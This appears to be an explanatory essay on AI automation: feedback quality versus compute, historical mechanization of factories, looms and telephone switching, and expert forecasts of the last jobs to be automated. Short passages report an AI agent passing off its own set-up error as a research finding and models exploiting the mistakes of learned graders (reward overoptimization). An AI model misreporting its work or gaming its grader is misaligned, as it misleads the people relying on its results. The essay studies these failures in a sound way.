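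The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that involve judgment. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but still produced a chart too crowded to read easily, whereas a human designer drew a clean, simple one. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22 percent of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing, whereas an experienced researcher would probably have suspected a problem with the set-up.

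AI is nonetheless taking over some of this work. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task from the trial because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch's staff now partly automate their chart-making, even though the newer models that Hong tested in November still fell short of an employee.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They note that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks with easily checked answers. In their trial, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that agents wrote.

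This shows that a gap exists, but only repeated tests of both kinds of work could show whether it is growing. AI has improved at some work that only people can judge, such as the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. If open-ended tasks start out harder, the gap in scores can widen even while the odds of success rise equally fast on both kinds of task.

However, a shortage of good feedback fits the pattern better than difficulty alone. AI has proved a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for over a century, but it has not managed the much smaller task of choosing between two research proposals. A proof checker can correctly mark millions of attempted proofs, while no comparable check exists for research proposals.

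### How far compute can replace good feedback

A simple model shows how much a poor judge of quality wastes. Suppose AI writes n research proposals whose quality follows a bell curve, and a judge picks the one it rates highest. If r is the correlation between the judge's ratings and true quality, then on average:

quality of the chosen proposal = r × quality of the best of n

judge's accuracy on random pairs = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

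Quality here is measured in standard deviations above the average proposal, and the arcsine is in radians. A judge who ranks about 60 percent of pairs correctly has an r of 0.31, and one who ranks about 77 percent correctly has an r of 0.75.

| Proposals written | Perfect judge | 77 percent accurate | 60 percent accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.15 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.88 | 0.78 |
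| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.89 | 1.19 |

The less accurate judge needs 10,000 proposals to do about as well as the more accurate one does with ten. Improving from Fable 5's score on *TASTE* to the experts' would therefore help about as much as using a thousand times more compute to write proposals. This comparison is rough, because it treats the experts' preferences as correct and *TASTE* used pairs that were unusually far apart. But it explains why running thousands of agents at once worked so well for mathematics and would help much less with choosing what to study.

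Training on unreliable judgments takes more data. If disagreements between experts come from independent, random errors, the number of comparisons a model needs grows as follows:

increase in comparisons needed = 1 ÷ (2 × agreement rate − 1)

A model needs about twice as many comparisons at 77 percent agreement as it would with perfect labels, and about 17 times as many at 53 percent. If perfect labels would have required 100,000 comparisons, and each takes an expert 20 minutes, 53 percent agreement raises the experts' time from about 17 working years to about 280. Training compute also rises, but only by about one order of magnitude, so expert time would probably run out first.

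That calculation fails if experts share the same mistake. If they all overrate proposals that sound ambitious, collecting more labels teaches the model to overrate them too.

Developers can stretch scarce expert time with a learned grader, a model trained on people's judgments that then scores far more work than people could. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, used one to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model. People preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger, so better feedback improved the answers more than a great deal of extra compute did.

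A well-known weakness of learned graders, though, is that models can exploit their mistakes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a large grader in place of human judgment and training smaller graders to imitate it. As they optimised a model against a small grader, the large grader's score rose at first and then fell, because the model increasingly exploited the small grader's mistakes. Making the small grader larger, or training it on more data, allowed more improvement before the decline. Extra compute can therefore improve feedback, but only up to the quality of the judgments that the grader learned from.

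The problem still seems to affect the best models. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. Catalini and colleagues warn that when one AI checks another, both may miss the same errors and so give people false confidence.

Compute would also matter again if skills from checkable work carried over to work that is hard to check. Progress on freelance projects suggests that some do. The results on *TASTE* suggest that they carry over poorly, if at all, to judging research.

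The compute gap remains a reasonable measure for work on which experts agree, or where the outcome eventually becomes known. This includes diagnosis and most of what Polanyi had in mind, because people who reliably recognise a good result can supply the examples that a model needs. The compute gap is the wrong measure for choosing research directions and similar work, where the training signal is poor. A larger model trained on the same signal would mainly get better at satisfying it, so developers need better judgments before they can make good use of more compute.

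Full automation may not require a complete solution to this problem. AI only has to do such work as well as the people now paid to do it, and that standard is not very high, since experts agree with one another 53 percent of the time. But a firm that cannot measure the quality of human or AI work may be unable to tell when AI has met that standard.

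## What earlier waves of mechanization left to people

In the most modern American factories of the 1890s, people still did much of the work that called for judgment, such as overseeing and finishing. They also did a lot of simpler work, including steps that machines elsewhere could already do. If people had kept only the technically hardest tasks, we would have some reason to expect the tasks AI automates last to be the hardest too. But if people kept tasks because labour was cheap or the volume was small, a list of the jobs people still do is little guide to how much compute those jobs would take to automate.

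### Factory steps that stayed manual

In 1894 Congress asked the US Commissioner of Labor, Carroll Wright, to investigate how machinery affected labour productivity. Over five years, Wright's staff recorded every step in making more than 600 manufactured products, such as a dozen steel garden rakes, both by traditional hand methods and in a factory. They published the results in 1899 as the *Hand and Machine Labor* study, which was so detailed that Wright could not calculate even summary figures from it.

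More than a century later, Atack, Margo and Rhode (2022), in *Mechanization Takes Command?*, matched 4,405 hand operations with the factory operations that did the same work. The factories used steam or water power for 55 percent of them. An expert in the history of technology then looked at the verbs describing the hand work, without seeing what the workers were making. For each verb, the expert judged whether machines anywhere in the world could do at least some work of that kind by 1900. The published totals imply this split:

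| Expert's judgment | Factory used power | Factory used no power |
|---|---|---|
| Machines could do some work of this kind | About 2,210 | About 1,400 |
| Machines could do little or none of it | 220 | About 570 |

About 71 percent of the unpowered operations were therefore of a kind machines could do. Technical difficulty did matter, since factories powered 61 percent of the operations in the top row and only 28 percent of those in the bottom row. The most common verbs in the top row described repetitive work such as cutting and sewing. Those in the bottom row included overseeing, finishing and marking, tasks that required judgment and varied from case to case.

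The 71 percent is probably too high, because one verb can cover both easy and hard work. Cutting an iron bar to length, for example, is simpler than cutting leather around its flaws. Still, one shoe factory in the study had people cut out leather parts with scissors and knives even though steam-powered presses could do the job. The records don't include the owners' reasons, but a machine that works is worth buying only if it costs less than the labour it replaces.

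The work left to people was often not the most skilled. *De-skilling* (Atack, Margo and Rhode, 2023) found that adopting powered machinery reduced the skill that factory work required. Factories replaced craftsmen with semi-skilled machine operators, unskilled workers and a smaller number of mechanics.

### What a power loom could not do

In weaving, by contrast, some of the leftover tasks were hard to mechanize. A handloom weaver raised and lowered one set of threads, passed a shuttle carrying another thread between them, pushed the new thread into place and wound up the finished cloth. Bessen (2008) explains in *More Machines or Better Machines?* that the first power looms did all of this. People still had to replace empty bobbins, mend broken yarn and free stuck shuttles. Engineers did not manage to automate bobbin changes until the Northrop loom at the end of the nineteenth century.

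Bessen's model of the loom shows why such interruptions determined how much labour each yard of cloth took:

labour per yard = sum of (time to deal with each kind of interruption ÷ yards woven between such interruptions) + time spent only watching

Suppose a bobbin runs out every third of a yard and takes half a minute to replace, and a thread breaks every two yards and takes two minutes to mend. The weaver then spends 1.5 minutes per yard on bobbins and 1 minute on broken threads. Running the loom twice as fast doesn't reduce the weaver's time per yard, because the interruptions come twice as often. An automatic bobbin changer reduces that time from 2.5 minutes to 1, and after that only stronger thread or quicker mending can reduce it further.

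By 1902 an American weaver tended seven or eight looms and produced over 25 times as much cloth per hour as a weaver making comparable cloth a century earlier, a 96 percent cut in labour per yard. *Toil and Technology* (Bessen 2015) gives a figure of 98 percent for power looms over the nineteenth century, which left one-fiftieth of the labour. Employment can grow after such a cut only if people buy more than 50 times as much cloth. Cloth became much cheaper, and people evidently did buy that much more, since the number of factory weaving jobs rose. Weavers' wages also rose sharply late in the century, as the skill of coordinating several looms became more valuable.

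These figures leave out the handloom weavers whom the factories displaced. In Britain, handloom weavers outnumbered all cotton factory workers until 1833, according to the Stone Center's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026). Factory employment started to grow faster in the early 1820s, but the number of handloom weavers did not fall until the 1830s. So people kept weaving by hand for years after machines could do the work, while their working conditions and quality of life got worse.

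Bank tellers are a more recent case of partial automation. Cash machines took over their most common tasks, and Bessen reports that the average urban branch in the US needed 13 tellers in 2004, down from 20 in 1988. But branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened 43 percent more of them in urban areas. Together, these changes would have reduced the number of urban tellers by only about 7 percent.

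### One occupation out of 271

Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, traced the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census to 2010. Only one, elevator operator, had disappeared mainly because of automation.

This is weak evidence that some tasks in every job are very hard to automate. An occupation stays in the census as long as people do any of its tasks, so machines could take over 19 of a job's 20 tasks without removing it from the list. The comparison also counts only jobs that disappeared because machines took over the work. Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950* reports that another 32 occupations disappeared because demand fell and five because technology made them obsolete. Boarding-house keepers are in the first group and telegraph operators in the second. If those counts are right, 37 of the 38 lost occupations disappeared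 for reasons other than machines taking over the work.

Sources disagree about why elevator operators lasted so long. Fox News dates the automatic elevator to 1900 and says Americans took another five decades to feel comfortable using one. But The Health Care Blog cites an elevator engineer who dates electronic signal control to 1924, automatic doors to 1948 and the first elevator without an operator to 1950. If the engineer's dates are right, much of the delay came from missing technology and less of it from public unease.

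### Ninety years to replace a switchboard

Telephone operators connected callers by plugging wires into a switchboard, a task that sounds easy to automate. Almon Strowger invented an automatic switch in 1889, but AT&T, which ran most of the US telephone system, did not install its first dial telephones until 1919 or close its last manual exchange until 1978. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) investigates why the change took so long.

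The first 30 years of delay had partly technical causes. When AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s, it neither saved much money nor improved the service. Switching was also linked to almost everything else the company did. Operators timed calls for billing, helped callers who had the wrong number and dealt with emergencies. AT&T had to find other ways to do all this, as well as replace telephones and directories, train customers and get regulators to approve new prices.

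After 1919 the main obstacle was the small size of many exchanges. The number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of subscribers:

possible connections = n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

An exchange area with 45,000 subscribers has about a billion possible connections, and one with 2,000 has about 2 million. The larger area has 22 times as many subscribers but 500 times as many connections, so automatic switching saved far more there. Feigenbaum and Gross found that large cities adopted it much sooner:

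| City's rank by size in 1910 | Share with automatic switching by 1940 |
|---|---|
| 1 to 50 | 98% |
| 51 to 100 | 79% |
| 101 to 500 | 31% |
| Below 500 | 7% |

The last places to get automatic telephone switching were not the hardest to automate. AT&T's last manual exchange served Santa Catalina Island in California, which had about 2,000 residents. Some independent companies had adopted Strowger's switch early for small rural exchanges, where it was difficult to staff a switchboard around the clock.

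AT&T was a regulated monopoly, which might have weakened its incentive to cut costs. Feigenbaum and Gross doubt that this explains the delay, because regulators let the company raise prices to cover new equipment. Britain and Australia, which had state-run telephone services, took 64 and 79 years to go from their first automatic exchange to closing their last manual one.

### Changing the work to suit the machine

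AT&T put letters next to the numbers on the telephone dial so that customers could enter the first letters of an exchange's name themselves, and its switches never had to recognize spoken names. AT&T had changed the environment so that a simpler machine could do the job, much as Waymo made driving easier by mapping its cities in advance. The lettered dial also gave some of the operator's work to customers. Bessen points out that this kind of self-service can eliminate a job without reducing the total amount of work.

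Companies can also change the product so that a task is no longer needed. A traditional shoemaker traced each customer's feet and carved a pair of lasts, the wooden forms that give shoes their shape, which took about 54 minutes a pair. *"Automation" of Manufacturing in the Late Nineteenth Century* (Atack, Margo and Rhode, 2019) describes a factory that bought lasts in standard sizes and used each for thousands of pairs. The factory no longer had to measure each customer's feet, and customers accepted shoes that fitted less exactly.

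The tomato harvest is an even clearer case. People pick tomatoes by judging which are ripe and handling them gently, which are both hard for a machine. In 1942 Jack Hanna, a plant researcher, began breeding tomatoes that would all ripen together and survive rough treatment, according to UC Davis' *Tomato industry saviors*. The engineer Coby Lorenzen joined him in 1949 to build a harvester. They had a working machine by 1959, and UC Davis' *Remaking Tomatoes for Robotic Harvesters* reports that nearly all US tomatoes for sauce, ketchup and other processed foods are now harvested by machine.

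Cheap labour reduced the demand for such a machine. Growers could hire Mexican workers through a government scheme, the Bracero program, and well into the 1950s few people took the project seriously, as de la Peña (2013) recounts. By 1963 growers had heard that the program might end, which could deprive them of 80 percent of their cheap pickers, according to UC Davis. They then quickly put their hopes in the harvester and a tough new tomato, VF-145. A change in the rules on foreign workers thus did much to bring about the automation of a task engineers had worked on for over a decade.

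Redesigning a task can greatly reduce the ability a machine needs. AI may therefore need less compute to take over today's work than to do every task the way people do it. But redesign can be slow. Breeding a tomato suitable for machine harvesting took much longer than the one year Davidson allows for such changes.

Some work also allows little redesign. Surgeons can't standardize their patients' organs, and workers in some places still pick fresh tomatoes by hand. Even the redesigned harvest left some work to people. Soundings' *Revolution in the Tomato Industry* describes workers beside a conveyor on the harvester, removing green or mouldy tomatoes and clods of dirt.

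### New tasks that machines created

Sorting tomatoes on a moving harvester was a new task, and factories created many more. Making one type of men's shoe took 72 tasks by hand and 173 in the factory, 80 of them using steam power. Across all the products that Atack and colleagues analysed, a third of factory tasks had no equivalent in hand production, and only 4 percent of hand tasks disappeared altogether. The new tasks included running the steam engine, supervising workers and inspecting goods that had passed through many hands.

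New tasks added to the list of work left to automate, but many were short. They made up 16 percent of labour time in factories, which needed about a seventh as much labour as hand production for the same output. The new tasks therefore took about 2 percent of the hours needed to make the same goods by hand. Manufacturing employment grew mainly because factories produced much more.

People who lose their old tasks may not be the ones who get the new ones. When a city switched to dial telephones, the number of operators fell by nearly half, while telephone companies hired more clerks and mechanics. *Answering the Call of Automation*, by Feigenbaum and Gross, reports that later generations of young women were just as likely to have jobs, some of them in new kinds of work. But a decade after the switch, the women who had been operators when it happened were more likely to be in lower-paid work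 or out of work.

New tasks do not count towards Davidson's compute gap, but they could still delay the point at which people have nothing left to do.

### Whether a general model would repeat the pattern

Most of these machines did one job. A sewing machine was no help in boring metal, so each task that remained needed its own invention, and enough people had to be doing that task to repay the cost:

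smallest workforce worth replacing = fixed cost of automating the task ÷ saving per worker over the machine's life

Suppose a special machine costs $5 million to develop and saves $50,000 per worker each year for ten years. It is worth developing only if it replaces at least ten workers. If a general AI model can learn the task for $50,000, it is worth using even if the task takes up only a tenth of one person's time. Many tasks that people kept because of low volume could then be automated, and the history of special-purpose machines would overstate the length of the tail.

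The history of steam power is a reason not to assume that this will happen. The steam engine was also general, in that it could drive a loom or a lathe, but someone still had to invent each machine. If AI models need separate training data for each kind of work, they may be more like the engine than like a worker who can move from one task to another. The size of the tail would then depend on how much each set of data costs and how many people do the work it covers.

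The telephone exchanges suggest a different limit. AT&T could use the same invention in every town, but it had to install new equipment, wiring and telephones in each one. Software is much cheaper to copy, so low volume should be less of an obstacle to automating office work than it was to automating switchboards. Robots are closer to AT&T's case, because a small workshop has to buy and install one even if the model that controls it costs almost nothing to copy.

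General ability does not automatically remove the dependencies between tasks either. Feigenbaum and Gross cite the argument that firms adopted AI relatively quickly for self-contained problems, such as detecting financial fraud, and more slowly for drug discovery, where using AI affects many other activities. However, a general model could help with the reorganisation. Atack and colleagues suggest that AI might make it cheaper to reassign and rearrange tasks, which AT&T's switches could not do.

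A general model might also do the new tasks that automation creates. A power loom could not inspect its own cloth or manage the workers who tended it, so people did those jobs. An AI that can do a clerk's old work may be able to learn the clerk's new work, unless that work is checking the AI and people don't trust it to check itself.

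## Which occupations experts expect to be automated last

In spring 2026, most experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) thought AI would surpass nearly all office professionals this century, with 2050 as the middle estimate. LEAP is a large forecasting panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, whose answers appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

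The institute asked about artificial general intelligence, which it defined as a publicly sold AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90 percent of the non-physical tasks and may cost up to five times as much as human labour to run. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most panelists will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Together, these answers imply roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050.

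This definition leaves out most of the long tail. A system could meet it while people still did all physical work and a tenth of the tasks in every office job.

Other recent panels have forecast employment instead of ability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) surveyed 69 leading economists, among others, between October 2025 and February 2026. The economists ranked 43 groups of occupations by expected job growth to 2030. Most expected declines for keyboard clerks and customer service clerks (HRD, *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force*), and assemblers and machine operators also ranked near the bottom (InvestmentNews, *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*). Forecasters in Metaculus' *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* expect the US occupations most exposed to AI to shrink by 17.2 percent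 by 2035 and the least exposed to grow by 4.6 percent. In a Pew survey described in Shibu's *These 3 Professions Are Most Likely to Vanish* (2025), more than 1,000 AI experts considered cashiers, journalists and factory workers most at risk.

These forecasts concern the jobs that will shrink first. They provide little evidence about which tasks will be automated last, since employment in an occupation can grow while machines take over most of its work, as happened in weaving. The most detailed evidence on the last occupations to be automated is older.

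### The jobs that researchers put last in 2023

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al.) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Participants estimated when 39 tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do the task within a year if the lab chose to.

The experts gave AI at least an even chance of being able to do 33 of the 39 tasks within ten years. Five of the remaining six were research tasks: working out the physical laws of a virtual world, replicating a machine-learning paper, carrying out and writing up a machine-learning study, routinely producing publishable theorems, and solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics. The sixth, wiring a new house, was the only manual one.

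Participants also gave dates for the automation of four occupations, with retail salespeople and truck drivers first, then surgeons, and AI researchers last. According to HolonIQ's *How likely are different occupations to be fully automated* (2023), participants in the 2022 round estimated the chance of full automation within 50 years at 90 percent for truck drivers, 80 percent for retail salespeople and about 50 percent for surgeons.

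When participants in 2023 named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last, the most common answers fell into these groups:

| Group of occupations | Answers |
|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 91 |
| Life, physical and social science | 77 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 56 |
| Management | 49 |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 39 |

Construction and repair were not in the top five. The list is nearly the reverse of Erdil's predicted order, in which mathematics and science come early and plumbing comes late. Part of the reason may be that the AI researchers surveyed know the difficulties of their own work better than those of plumbing. They also answered questions about surgeons and AI researchers in the same part of the survey, which may have brought medicine and computing to mind.

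### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

Grace and colleagues asked about full automation in two ways. One group of 1,714 participants estimated when unaided machines could do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another 774 estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The first group gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2047, and the second by 2116, 69 years later.

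The date when machines can do every task and the date when they can do every occupation should nearly coincide. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do everything a surgeon or a teacher does. If anything, full automation of occupations should come first, because some tasks belong to no occupation. Yet experts gave even-odds dates for automating surgeons and AI researchers that were later than 2047, when they expected machines to be better than people at everything.

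The difference depends heavily on which probability one looks at. The bottom row below comes from Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, who recalculated the results with the original method:

| Chance that it is feasible | Every task | Every occupation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 2027 | 2037 | 10 years |
| 50 percent | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
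| 80 percent | 2110 | 2843 | 733 years |

One interpretation is that participants believe in a long tail of hard tasks. They may take "task" to mean something self-contained, such as reading a scan, and "occupation" to include coordination, responsibility and other work that a job description leaves out. The same large difference appeared in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it is not an accident of one sample.

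But a consistent effect of wording would also reappear every time, and there is good evidence that wording matters. Half of the participants named the year by which a milestone had a given chance of being feasible, and half gave its chance by a given year. For the question about every task, answers to the first version put a 50% chance 17 years away, and answers to the second put it 34 years away. Participants also had to think of one of the hardest occupations to automate before giving a date for all occupations, and only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

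A third estimate comes from asking participants how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level ability since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach that level in 19 years, which is much closer to the 24 years implied by 2047 than to the 93 implied by 2116.

Even experts who sincerely believe in a long tail of hard tasks could hardly think that compute is the only obstacle. Davidson estimates that, without help from AI, effective compute would grow by half an order of magnitude a year. At that rate, 69 years would add about 35 orders of magnitude, while the top of Davidson's range for the whole compute gap is eight.

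### Frey and Osborne's three barriers

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne made the best-known earlier forecast in 2013. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) explains their method. Machine-learning experts judged whether whole occupations could be automated, and Frey and Osborne trained a classifier on those judgments and on descriptions of each occupation's tasks and skills. They applied it to 702 occupations and concluded that 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk of automation. Three barriers protected the rest: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence.

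*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) reviews how well each barrier has held up. The creativity barrier weakened early. In one study the paper cites, people rated jokes by ChatGPT 3.5 at least as funny as jokes written by people. In another, several language models averaged 82 percent on tests of emotional intelligence, compared with 56 percent for people. A written test measures only part of social intelligence, though, and a high score does not show that a model could calm a frightened patient or win the trust of a hostile negotiator.

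Broady and colleagues are also optimistic about robots, citing one that plays badminton. That is a poor guide to general dexterity, since robots in 2026 are bad at inserting plugs and tubes. Perception and manipulation should be two separate barriers, because Waymo's cars perceive city streets well without handling anything. AI has acquired these abilities in rough order, starting with writing, followed by written social skills and much of perception, and it still lacks skilled handwork. Frey and Osborne identified real difficulties, but their list gave no reason to expect creative work to be automated so long before handwork.

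Their risk scores have also been inconsistent predictors of changes in employment. Broady and colleagues compared the scores with US job numbers from 2019 to 2024 for 70 occupations. Employment of telemarketers, who had a 99 percent probability of automation, fell by 51 percent, but employment of roofers, who had a 90 percent probability, grew by 5 percent. On average, employment fell by 3 percent in high-risk occupations and by 6 percent in moderate-risk ones. The pandemic distorted employment in these years, and most of AI's recent progress came after 2024, so the comparison is a weak test of what machines can do.

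### How earlier forecasts turned out

The 2016 survey of 352 researchers, by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, is old enough to check. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, scored its forecasts for 32 tasks in February 2023 using the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The experts' forecasts scored 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50 percent every time. The score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the task had become feasible and 0 if it had not, so lower is better. The experts had expected about nine of the tasks to be feasible by then, and ten were.

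The experts predicted how many tasks would be feasible much better than they predicted which ones. Someone who gave every task a 28 percent chance, which also implies nine successes, would have scored 0.22. Rethink Priorities rounded the experts' probabilities down, which made the experts' score slightly worse. Of the eight tasks that the experts gave at least a 50 percent chance, four were feasible, and the other four were folding laundry and three computer-game tasks. Of the 24 tasks they thought less likely, six were feasible, and all six involved language, code or video.

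The experts were most wrong about mathematics. Their median forecast was that AI would fold laundry as well as a shop worker in five and a half years, match the best entrants in the Putnam university mathematics competition in 35 years, and routinely produce theorems for top journals in 50. Ten years after those forecasts, AI is solving famous open problems.

More recent forecasts had the same weakness. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports how divided experts were in 2025 about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The table compares that forecast and several others with events up to December 2026:

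| Milestone | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Solve a long-standing problem from a list of them, with no further human input | 2023: even odds only after 2047 | May 2026, the unit distance conjecture |
| Solve a Millennium Prize Problem | 2025: a quarter of experts gave an 81 percent chance by 2040, another quarter only 30 percent | September 2026 |
| Carry out a machine-learning study and write a conference-quality paper, given one sentence | 2023: even odds more than ten years away | Not established; reviewers rejected agents' papers in the trial by Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan |
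| Wire a new house | 2023: even odds more than ten years away | Not yet |
| Longest software task done with 80 percent success by the end of 2026 | Spring 2026: 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 8, while the survey was still open |

The Navier–Stokes proof would not satisfy the first row, because OpenAI's staff steered the agents, but the unit distance proof does.

Forecasts about AI research have held up better so far. In 2023, researchers expected their own occupation to be the last of the four to become automatable, and AI still judges research proposals poorly. But between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which they gave AI research a 50% chance of being automatable moved about 22 years closer. A commenter on Rethink Priorities' analysis adds that participants in 2022 expected several milestones to take five years, but ChatGPT met them within months.

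### Why experts expect some jobs to last

The reasons for expecting a job to last matter more to the compute gap than the dates do. In Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, professional forecasters say warehouse and moving jobs might survive for now because humanoid robots are slow and expensive, use a lot of energy, and still have immature perception and dexterity. One forecaster points out that factories would have to build more than 2 million robots to replace 7 million workers, even if each robot covered three shifts a day. Another nonetheless expects automation to affect these jobs soon.

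Trust, legal responsibility and a preference for dealing with people could also keep people in jobs. More training compute would help with some of these obstacles and not with others:

| Reason a job might last | Would more training compute remove it? |
|---|---|
| The reasoning is too hard for AI | Often, as mathematics shows |
| Nobody can easily tell good work from bad | Not without better judgments to train on |
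| Robots lack dexterity | Partly, but they also need recordings of skilled work and probably a sense of touch |
| Robots are slow, costly and scarce | Mostly not; this takes better hardware and more factories |
| Customers do not trust the machine | Only if they distrust it because of mistakes that a better model would avoid |
| Someone has to be liable for harm | No, though fewer mistakes would make the liability cheaper to insure |
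| People want a person in the role | No |

Surgery involves nearly all of these, so we can't tell from a late date for surgeons which obstacle a respondent had in mind. Grace and colleagues told participants to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to ignore any intrinsic advantage of being human, as with serving on a jury. If participants followed these instructions, a preference for people cannot explain the date of 2116. Some may not have, because it is hard to imagine a nurse's job without considering that patients want a human.

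### How much weight the forecasts can bear

The 2023 sample was large, and Grace and colleagues found no strong sign that people with unusual views were more likely to take part. But the median participant spent about 16 minutes on the whole survey, and only 7.6 percent said they had previously thought a great deal about when machines would outperform people at everything.

The median also hides disagreement among participants. Adamczewski found that their estimates of the chance of automating every occupation by 2100 clustered near zero and near 100 percent, so a date in the middle reflects few people's views. Adamczewski combined the questions about tasks and occupations into a single forecast, which gives a 20 percent chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103.

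Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the events of 2025 about as well as people who expected it later, so short-run accuracy does not show which cluster to believe.

Experts also disagree about where the compute gap begins. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports a 2018 survey in which the median respondent thought AI could already feasibly automate 21.5 percent of human tasks, and expected that share to reach 40 percent within five years and 60 percent within ten. By that estimate, AI had passed Davidson's starting point before GPT-3 existed, but Davidson judged that the AI of 2022 was still well short of it.

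These surveys are reasonable evidence that many researchers expect a long delay before the last jobs are automated, but they are poor evidence about which jobs those will be and worse evidence about compute. Grace and colleagues asked only about computing's past contribution. Participants thought its falling cost had contributed more to a decade of progress than researchers' effort, data, funding or algorithms, but many answered 0 or 100 percent, which suggests they misunderstood the question.
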